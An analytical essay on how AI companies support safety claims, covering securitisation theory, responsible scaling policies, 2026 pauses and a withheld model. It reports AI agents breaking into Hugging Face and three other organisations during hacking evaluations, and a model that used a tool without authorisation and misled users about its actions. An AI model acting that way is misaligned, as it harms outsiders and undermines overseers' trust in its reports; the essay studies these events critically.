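Tiered access makes sense for security. Someone testing a hospital's network for weaknesses asks many of the same questions as someone planning to attack it, so a classifier that processes only the questions will either hinder the tester or help the attacker. Checking who is asking helps the developer tell them apart. But this depends on how good the checks are, and Anthropic told investors that its verification of customers varies with the channel they use to reach its models. An attacker who obtained a trusted user's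 account might face no classifier.

Commercial pressure also moves the boundary between tiers. Customers complained that the first versions of Fable and Mythos refused too many legitimate requests. When Anthropic updated the models in September 2026, it said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

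We can't tell from these figures whether the new versions are less safe. False alarms can fall because a classifier is more accurate and still catches the same attacks, as Anthropic's later classifiers did in the company's own tests, or because it is looser and lets more attacks through. To tell which has happened, we would need to know what share of harmful requests each version catches in the same test.

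In the same week, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that wanted only to look safe could probably have found something cheaper. But if OpenAI couldn't have justified releasing Astra without stronger safeguards, the expense was also part of the cost of selling it.

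### What customers and insurers ask for

There is less evidence that customers buy a model because of its safety tests. The complaints about Fable and Mythos concerned cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, which suggests that some customers wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, so it has a financial reason to listen when customers say safeguards interrupt their work.

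In one case, Anthropic lost a customer because it restricted how its models could be used. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance at home and weapons that operate with full autonomy. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

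Those customers would be reacting to a quarrel with the government rather than to safety test results. But the case shows that the audience for a safety claim can make security claims of its own. A powerful buyer can call a company a risk even if the company presents itself as the careful supplier.

Insurers have an obvious reason to ask about testing before they cover a developer's losses. Anthropic's prospectus, however, is evidence that the losses may be too big to insure. Nolan quotes its warning that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover the harm. Lower premiums for models that outsiders have red-teamed would be better evidence that testing helps a company get insurance, and purchasing rules that make such tests a condition of the contract would be better evidence that it helps sales. Both practices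 are plausible, but these cases don't document them.

### What investors read

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

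The section's length is a poor measure of how seriously the company takes safety. It also covers chip supplies, cloud contracts and regulation. Companies also have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about.

Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand, finances and results. It also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. Investors who care only about money therefore have a reason to care about safety, including at companies whose shares they don't own.

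The prospectus also repeats the pattern that Spelda and Stritecky found in the 2023 announcements. Anthropic admits that it can't guarantee safety, and presents its sale of shares as a step towards reducing risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, says that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI, even though it admits that its models' abilities could grow faster than its means of keeping them safe.

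Companies describe safety differently to different audiences. Anthropic presents safety as an improvement customers can expect in its launch announcements, but warns in its prospectus that it may fail to make its models safe. Both descriptions can be true, but misleading investors carries legal penalties that a vague launch announcement usually doesn't.

None of this shows that safety claims raise the share price. CBS News reports that observers expect Anthropic's value to exceed $1 trillion, so the warnings don't seem to have deterred investors. A study of whether investors pay more for a company they consider safe would have to separate the effect of its safety work from the effects of its models and growth.

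### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies set their own safety frameworks, and competition puts pressure on those commitments. Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause.

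Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. The RAND Corporation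 describes its own highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

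| Policy | Restraint promised | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Extreme emergency only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The same | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are safe | No duty to delay in other cases |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards for high-risk models | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

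Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to release is strongest. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, and the current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

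Williams and Freund at first criticised Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy but came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is more critical. It argues that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to release and relies on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

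The case for honesty is persuasive, but it also supports Spelda and Stritecky's argument. Many people believed the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Even if the company would never have paused, the pledge lent credibility to its releases for more than two years.

Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards, and some later changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of its risk reports. Other changes are harder to judge. In May 2025, the same month it began applying its third level of safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard for that level had to stop. Between April and July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical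 weapons once. It gave reasons each time, and a threshold that measures the wrong thing should change. But when a company revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or made its own task easier.

### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI attached four conditions to its exception. Before it adjusts its requirements, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

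The reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm and may only send customers to a less careful company. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this provision when it appeared.

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but not by much if the rival is very careless. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and three companies scored 90, 80 and 40. If a company could drop to just above its least careful rival, the first two could both fall to 41. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent this. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, so outsiders can easily check only one of the four conditions, the public acknowledgement.

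### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Safety testing does more than make releases acceptable. In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies repeatedly held releases back after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

| Company | What it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | It released GPT-6 Astra in September, with restrictions |
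| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | It set stricter rules for training |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It may train later models from the same base |

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, and released the new versions the next day. Holding back some training environments evidently didn't stop it from selling finished models. OpenAI's August pause also delayed Astra only briefly, if at all.

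Meta's delay is the least documented. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He used Meta's restraint to imply that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety tests can stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI cancelled the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its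 permissions. In one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the successor to GPT-6 Astra matters because none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared had led a company to withhold a model. But the decision was easier than it first seems. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so the failed tests had found a commercial defect as well as a danger. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market already, which made it cheaper to withhold the successor. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that is dangerous mainly to other people. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that description, and OpenAI released it with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

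Restraint can also make later claims more believable. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites the company's pauses and the withheld model as evidence that it is pacing its work. OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, but says they give it more confidence to move forward.

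A decision to hold back a model can therefore follow from a failed test and also protect the company's reputation. The two motives are hard to separate because either could lead a company to hold back a bad model and tell people about it. However, a company bound by its tests would hold back a failing model even if it expected no publicity, while one concerned mainly with credibility would do so mostly after an incident or before a sale of shares. All the cases in the table came after a widely reported incident, while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

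To judge whether safety tests constrain a company's releases, outsiders would need a record of every model it considered releasing, not just a list of those it withheld. The record would have to include the standard the company set before testing, the result, the decision and who made it. Suppose a company announces that it has withheld three models after bad results. It could make the same announcement whether the tests constrained it every time, because only those three failed, or hardly at all, because 30 failed and it released the other 27. The record would also have to cover later models built from earlier ones. If OpenAI trains a new model from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, readers would need to know whether it passed the tests that its predecessor failed, and whether the pass mark had changed.

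Anthropic's risk reports partly provide such a record. The company publishes one every three to six months and must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also review its decisions to give models to its own staff between reports, and say whether they still seem reasonable. Customers would otherwise never hear about these decisions, so they are better evidence of whether the rules constrain the company than a well-publicised pause. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to remove from the public version. A yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

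## Objections to the securitisation account, and rival explanations

One can accept everything Spelda and Stritecky write about the limits of alignment training and red teaming and still reject their explanation of why safety claims succeed. Their claims about the limits rest on experiments and proofs, but their explanation relies on securitisation theory. Scholars developed that theory to study foreign policy, policing and migration, and they still disagree about how to interpret it. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a 35-year debate that has split into "philosophical" and "sociological" camps, which correspond roughly to the Copenhagen and Paris schools.

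### Security without an emergency

By the Copenhagen School's definition, AI companies haven't securitised anything, because they don't ask an audience to let them break the normal rules. American companies don't normally need anyone's permission to release a model. The closest thing to an exceptional measure, the suspension of access to an Anthropic model, came from the government.

The Paris School avoids this objection by looking for routines instead of emergencies. In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) calls the two approaches the logic of routine and the logic of exception, and finds each incomplete. He argues that the logic of routine gives researchers little guidance on how to tell a security practice from any other political practice. Researchers who follow it should therefore explain why they chose the practices they study.

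If securitisation covers every routine for managing risk, the conclusion that AI safety work is securitisation is true but trivial. Restaurant hygiene inspection, for example, has all four characteristics of a security tool, yet calling it securitisation would tell us nothing about it. An inspector's tools, such as a thermometer and a checklist, determine what she does and what she reports, and the local council's rules come to fit what she can check. The routine also carries an image of danger, which is bacteria in the kitchen.

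The Paris School's writings suggest a narrower definition. In their 2010 essay, Balzacq and colleagues wrote that the label "security" lets a dominant group decide whom to protect and whom to treat as an object of fear and control. Bigo, quoted by Bourbeau, adds that institutions play on people's unease "to affirm their role as providers of protection and security". Together, these remarks imply that a security practice sorts people into the dangerous and the protected, and that those who run it gain authority from that danger.

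AI safety work meets the first condition only in part, because alignment training and red teaming sort answers rather than people. Spelda and Stritecky write that AI security practices are "no different than" those that sustain claims about migration, health or terrorism, but a refused prompt affects a person much less than a refused visa. The comparison fits tiered access far better, because a vetted customer and a stranger can type the same question and only the customer gets an answer. This resembles a border check, and the theory is probably more useful there than for the two methods Spelda and Stritecky chose.

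The second condition is harder to judge. Developers define the threat, set the threshold and decide whether a model has crossed it, which gives them a good deal of authority. But people could object on the same grounds to a restaurant that wrote its own hygiene code, inspected its own kitchen and published the result, without drawing on security studies. Securitisation theory adds something only if talk of danger gives companies authority that ordinary self-regulation wouldn't.

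Bourbeau also argues that the logic of routine makes the world look too stable. It is hard to explain through routines alone why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, or why several companies held back work in the summer of 2026. He suggests combining the two approaches. Speeches might start the process and routines sustain it, or routines might come first and speeches legitimise them afterwards.

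Safety routines such as red teaming existed before the 2023 announcements that Spelda and Stritecky cite, but companies had been talking about safety for even longer. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers run red-team exercises, and by 2022 three companies had published work of this kind.

### Warning and reassuring at once

AI executives warn that their technology could end in catastrophe and also assure customers that the latest product is safe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that the warnings protect the business. The tobacco industry responded to damaging evidence by asking for more research. In his account, AI companies instead point to future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and the companies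 seem like the only ones able to control their technology.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated a warning from a letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

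The sequence suggests a strategy of avoiding regulation, but the Act still placed new duties on developers of the most powerful models, which is an odd result for such a strategy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

The reassurance is a bigger problem for the theory, because it looks like the reverse of securitisation, which Wæver called desecuritisation. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, quotes the usual definition, "the shifting of issues out of emergency mode" and into normal political bargaining. Wæver had in mind détente, the easing of tension during the Cold War. Western governments tried to make the communist regimes feel safe enough to leave more contacts with the West to ordinary politics. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" If a company's safety claims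 have the same effect, Spelda and Stritecky have the direction wrong, and the company is desecuritising AI.

The best reply is Hansen's argument that nobody can desecuritise an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat, because the declaration still uses the language of security. Wæver likewise thought that people move past a security problem only when they stop discussing it as one. A system card that describes what a model knows about biological weapons, and then the safeguards against misuse, still uses the language of security, even if its conclusion is reassuring.

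Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard (2017) argue in *(De)securitisation dilemmas* that securitising and desecuritising moves often happen at the same time, and that scholars overlooked this because they normally assumed that one excluded the other. On their view, it is unsurprising for a company to warn and reassure in the same document. They also argue that combining the two moves can make long conflicts worse, so the reassurance may not be harmless.

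These replies save the theory, but if both warnings and reassurances count as securitisation, nothing a company could say about safety would count against it. Its defenders need to state what desecuritising AI would look like, and they could start with Hansen's four forms of desecuritisation. In change through stabilisation, an issue loses its security label while the larger conflict continues. In replacement, another threat takes its place. In rearticulation, people resolve the threat and return the issue to ordinary politics. In silencing, the issue drops out of politics altogether, along with the people it endangers.

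Hansen didn't write about AI, but her categories apply to it fairly well. Rearticulation would mean that regulators treated a chatbot roughly as they treat a dishwasher, with product liability, consumer tests and no talk of catastrophe. Launch announcements that list safety among a model's improvements suggest a shift in that direction, but the same companies still warn of disaster in other statements.

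Replacement and silencing fit what the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and told it not to focus on bias. Crime and weapons replaced discrimination among the official priorities. People harmed by biased answers are no safer for the change, and they lost the attention of a body that might have tested for the problem. Hansen discusses a study by Megan MacKenzie that shows a similar pattern, in which women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war were cut off from the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received.

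Warnings also carry risks for the people who make them, which Kayser-Bril's account leaves out. Wæver wrote that whoever invokes security raises the stakes and accepts a risk of losing. A company that says its product could cause a catastrophe gives governments a reason to restrict it and will find it hard to object when they do. That makes the warnings look less like pure marketing. Some executives may believe them, and others may have misjudged the consequences.

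### Acceptance that nobody has measured

Spelda and Stritecky write that security practices "made the claims acceptable". They infer this from policy, mainly Biden's executive order, and don't measure whether any audience accepted the claims.

This is a common weakness in the field. In *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, Baele and Jalea (2023) examined 171 articles published in 15 international relations journals between 1995 and 2020. They classed 89 as mainly theoretical. Of the 82 with empirical content, 48 had a clearly identifiable method, and only 13 of those fully explained and justified it. Three used quantitative methods. Baele and Jalea don't think quantitative methods are always better, and their choice of leading journals may have favoured theory. Still, a field with this record is little help in finding out whether an audience has accepted a claim.

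Other researchers have used a change in policy as a sign of acceptance. In their 2016 review, Balzacq and colleagues doubt that this works, because policy changes vary in size and nobody has said how large a change counts as acceptance. A change in policy can also have other causes. Suppose officials who thought red teaming sufficient would include it in an order 90 per cent of the time, and officials who merely had no better test would do so 80 per cent of the time. A reader who first thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the order, raise the probability of the first only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

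The Paris School's standard answer here, as Balzacq and colleagues note, is that a researcher who studies practices doesn't need to show that an audience agreed to anything. A fingerprint database affects travellers whether or not they approve of it. But Spelda and Stritecky can't use this answer, because their main claim is about acceptance. They could drop that claim and say only that the practices shape what developers build and what testers look for. That would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't explain why safety claims succeed.

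Measuring acceptance requires deciding whose acceptance matters. Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that gives the actor the power to go ahead. For a war, this may be a parliament. An American AI company approves its own releases, so it is hard to identify an enabling audience for them. Investors supply the money and customers the revenue, but neither has to believe that a model is safe. A customer may use a model for office work even if they think it poses risks to the world. In the EU, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, so it comes closer to being an enabling audience, but if it doesn't act, the reason might be approval, lack of staff or other priorities.

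Safety practices don't seem to have made the general public trust the AI industry. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, found that majorities of both American adults and AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This finding doesn't refute a claim about regulators or corporate buyers, and public trust might have been lower without the practices. It also doesn't show what people think when they learn that a company has tested a particular model.

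*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested in 2020 that knowing a laboratory has a red team could make its safety claims more trustworthy, if effective methods exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them. This is close to Spelda and Stritecky's mechanism, except that trust depends on the quality of the red teaming as well as on the routine of doing it.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups and give them all the same neutral description of a model. The first group would read nothing else, the second would also read the developer's warning about catastrophic risk, the third would also read a statement that the developer had red-teamed the model, and the fourth would read both. Everyone would then say whether the developer should be free to release the model.

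If the red-teaming statement raised approval by the same amount with and without the warning, the warning would not be adding to the statement's effect, and an ordinary account of reputation would be enough to explain the rise. Securitisation theory implies a larger rise among people who have read the warning, because the danger gives the protector authority. With 1,000 people in each group and approval near 50 per cent, the margin of error for the difference between the two rises would be about 6 percentage points. A second version could vary the quality of the testing, from an unexplained "extensive red teaming" to 10,000 independent tests with published results. If readers responded equally to both, they would be persuaded by the routine of testing rather than its quality.

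An experiment like this would show how people react to a short text, but not how a regulator behaves after months of meetings with a company. Interviews with officials, and the drafts they worked from, would be better evidence about government.

### Audit, ceremony and ordinary engineering

Sociologists had explanations for reassuring routines long before chatbots were red-teamed. In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they make the work more efficient. For example, a bus company must serve its required routes even if few passengers use them. An organisation that has the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which helps it get resources and survive.

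The formal structures that organisations adopt to look legitimate often conflict with getting the work done. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means letting daily work differ from the official structure. They also avoid close inspection, because it would expose the difference. People inside and outside the organisation sustain the arrangement by assuming everyone is acting in good faith. On this account, an AI company would have a red team because serious AI companies are expected to have one.

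Michael Power, a professor of accounting, studied the spread of auditing in Britain from finance to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described much of this auditing as ritual. Auditors check an organisation's own system for controlling its work and rarely examine the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce records that an auditor can check. Auditing can then become detached from the work, much as Meyer and Rowan described, or it can take over, so that people work to satisfy the audit. Power also noticed that scandals seldom discredit auditing, since people blame the particular audit and ask for more auditing.

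Power discussed an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public expects an audit to do things like detect fraud, but auditors say they provide an opinion on the accounts. The gap between safety guarantees and safety tests is very similar. This gives a way to explain Spelda and Stritecky's main observation without a theory of security.

The most mundane explanation is that developers are engineers with an unsolved problem, who use the methods they have and try to improve them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, fits this explanation. It describes red teaming as at an early stage, with disagreement about its definition, its goals, who should do it and how its results should affect decisions. It also says developers lack a mature method for turning stress test results into a number that settles whether to deploy a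 model.

The agenda proposes using AI systems to help supervise their own training, then monitoring the finished model and restricting it with computer security measures in case training fails to align it. Engineers treat other unreliable parts the same way. If two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 faults independently, both will miss the same fault 1 time in 10,000. If they always miss the same faults, the second adds nothing, so an engineer would want to test for shared failures.

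A critic could reply that admitting weaknesses and promising research is the pattern Spelda and Stritecky describe. Both readings fit the text, so choosing between them requires looking at what developers do. The table extends the arguments in the classic works by Power and by Meyer and Rowan to large language models, which those works predate.

| Explanation | Bad results | Response to a failure | Choice of tests |
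|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation | Published alongside the company's protections | More security work, and more say for those who do it | Tests that match the company's picture of the threat |
| Audit ritual | Published in a form that reviewers can check | Blame for one audit, then more auditing | Whatever is easiest to document |
| Ceremony | Kept from close inspection | Restored appearances and little change in the work | The same tests as respected competitors |
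| Engineering | Published with the method, unless publication is dangerous | A search for the cause, a repair and a new test | Tests where failure is most likely or most harmful |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. Anthropic published poor results for Claude Opus 5.5 in its own system card, which is hard to explain as pure ceremony. It also removed the evidence METR had found most informative. Ceremony easily explains the removal, but the company's stated worry about speeding up its rivals would also be a good engineering reason for it. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Meyer and Rowan would expect imitation on this scale, but engineers also copy one another, often for good reasons.

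Power's theory best explains the outside review of Anthropic's safety policy, which covers procedures but not decisions. Engineering best explains the classifiers that block help with weapons, since Anthropic measured and improved them from one version to the next, and a company interested only in appearances could have stopped much earlier. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which promised a solution in four years and lasted less than one, looks more like ceremony, although the people who joined it may have been serious.

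These explanations probably apply to different parts of the same company. A safety researcher may be doing careful engineering while the policy office copies a competitor's framework and the communications staff turn both into a launch announcement. The securitisation account has to explain something the others don't. The best candidate is the effect of warnings on a company's authority, but there is no direct evidence for that effect.

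### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. None of these organisations was supposed to be a target. In both cases, a company harmed outsiders by testing how dangerous its models were.

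Balzacq and colleagues claimed in their 2010 essay that any attempt to obtain maximum security always provokes maximum insecurity. They were writing about police, soldiers and borders, so applying the claim to AI agents is an extrapolation, but at first sight it fits well. To learn whether a model can hack, testers have to give it tools, a target and a reason to attack, and they sometimes also switch off its safeguards. This creates a small version of the danger they want to prevent, and in these cases they failed to contain it.

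The words "always" and "maximum" are still wrong. When a model tried to get into the evaluation system of Britain's AI Security Institute, an alert went off and no damage followed. The companies weren't seeking maximum security either, since stricter isolation would have been safer and they evidently didn't have it. If a laboratory leaks a virus it studies, people usually conclude that it needs better containment, not that studying viruses is the same as spreading them.

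The evaluations also revealed a danger that they had only partly created. Agents that leave their test environment to attack a stranger's system might do something similar while working for a paying customer. Without the tests, the companies might have found out later, after more harm had been done. Nobody knows how much harm testing prevents, so it can't be weighed against the harm testing causes. But anyone who claims that security practices only produce insecurity ignores the harm they prevent.

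Bigo also described a different process, in which routines produce insecurity by teaching people whom to fear, and this unease then justifies more routines. The break-ins were accidents in the ordinary sense, with real intrusions and real victims. They don't fit neatly with Wæver's view of security as a contest of wills either. One argument he listed against calling pollution a security threat was that nobody usually intends it. An agent that breaks into a company in pursuit of a goal is more purposeful than pollution, but no person had decided to attack Hugging Face.

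What happened afterwards is closer to Bigo's process. The incidents made people more worried about AI agents, and much of the response was more monitoring, more review and a larger role for outside evaluators. Power would have expected the same. Companies and politicians asked for more evaluations under stricter rules, rather than concluding that evaluations were a bad way to establish safety. They may well be right, because abandoning the tests would leave everyone knowing less.

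The companies' responses combined reform with reassurance. OpenAI's extra monitoring uses more computing power, and training models without live internet access, which the company now favours, removes one route for an agent to reach a stranger's computer. These look like engineering fixes. The pauses and delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are harder to classify. They may have made later models safer, but OpenAI and Meta also cited their own restraint to reassure the public that they were being careful, a claim that could still be true.

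How much of this was reform depends on whether the repairs worked. OpenAI's wider pause in September suggests that its August measures weren't enough, though a company that watches its agents more closely will also catch more of what they do. A useful test would be to rerun the agents in a sealed copy of the network under the conditions of the July break-in, first with the old safeguards and then with the new ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs led to an attempted break-in with the old safeguards and only 2 of 1,000 did with the new ones, the company would have evidence of a real improvement in that situation. Outsiders would need to confirm that the copy had stayed sealed.

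## Proposals for better-supported safety claims

A developer can make a safety claim easier to believe by claiming less or by offering better evidence. Safety claims about large language models have four main weaknesses. Tests cover too few inputs, companies disclose too little about the tests, too few kinds of people take part in them, and the company selling the model usually judges the results. No proposal addresses all four weaknesses, and some create new problems.

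### Small models for one domain

Spelda and Stritecky want developers to train many small models, each restricted to one kind of work, alongside the large general-purpose ones. This should improve coverage, because testers know which tasks to try, and participation, because the developer can tell who needs a say. A hiring model mainly affects applicants and recruiters, while a general chatbot could affect almost anyone. An existing regulator could also supervise the models in its own field, so governments wouldn't have to duplicate its expertise in a separate AI agency.

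They count a model as small if it has up to about 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, so the model fits on a high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A hospital or a town council could run one without renting a data centre.

Their three examples come from companies that took an existing small model and trained it further for their own purposes.

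| Company and task | Small model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn: match candidates with jobs and explain the matches | EON-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | As good as or better than GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and more cost-effective |
| Microsoft: turn plain-language requests into code for the system that supplies hardware to its Azure cloud | Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | More accurate than GPT-4-turbo, and cheaper |
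| Nvidia: answer chip engineers' questions, write design scripts and analyse bugs | Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters | The best version matched or beat Llama 2 70B on individual tasks, and was more cost-effective |

Microsoft's comparison was reasonably fair to the large model, since GPT-4-turbo's prompts included the small models' training examples. Microsoft also said the cost of adapting the small model was negligible. Nvidia's best version was slightly above the 8-billion limit, but the smaller one also performed well.

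These results concern cost and accuracy. In each case, Spelda and Stritecky also say that the small model's alignment is more manageable, but they report no measurement of this. To test it, the same red team could spend equal time on EON-8B and a large model doing the same job. The testers might count how often an applicant's ranking changes when only the name on the CV is different.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the argument about coverage is right. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 independent tests. If it spreads them evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each gets 100 tests, and passing them all puts the upper bound on the failure rate for that task at about 3 in 100. If it tests only one task, the bound drops to about 3 in 100,000. But reaching that level for all 1,000 tasks would take 100 million tests, however many models share the work. Specialisation reduces the number of tests only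 where a developer can leave out tasks that its customers don't need.

Specialising these models may also make them less safe. Qi and colleagues found that further training, which all three companies relied on, can weaken a model's alignment even when the examples are harmless. A specialised model also keeps much of what its base model learned, so a user may be able to get it to do other tasks. For Microsoft's task, a program could reject any output that isn't permitted code, but no program can check LinkedIn's written explanations so strictly. Restricting what a model can output may therefore improve safety more than making the model smaller.

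The proposal has also become harder to apply since the companies made these comparisons. Developers have replaced all the large models in the table and now sell agents that use tools and move between tasks. An agent that books a business trip might read emails, compare prices, fill in forms and pay. A company could divide these tasks among four specialised models, but it would still need a general-purpose model to coordinate them.

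Small models remain a sensible choice for repetitive work with a well-defined result, which is much of what the three companies wanted. A developer can similarly limit an agent's permissions to what its task requires. An agent that sorts job applications doesn't need access to the payroll or the open internet. These limits have to be enforced from outside the model, because a model may exceed them. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

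### Fully open models

When auditing is the top priority, Spelda and Stritecky prefer fully open models to open-weight ones as the base for specialised models. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and the code to run them. Developers of fully open models also publish the training data and methods, as the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models.

This improves disclosure and lets outsiders run their own tests. They can also check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. A model might give safe answers to 95 of 100 questions it saw in training and to only 70 of 100 new ones. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell which of these scores a company is reporting.

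However, a developer can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, users can trivially remove the safeguards from open-weight models. It gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though the original has been withdrawn.

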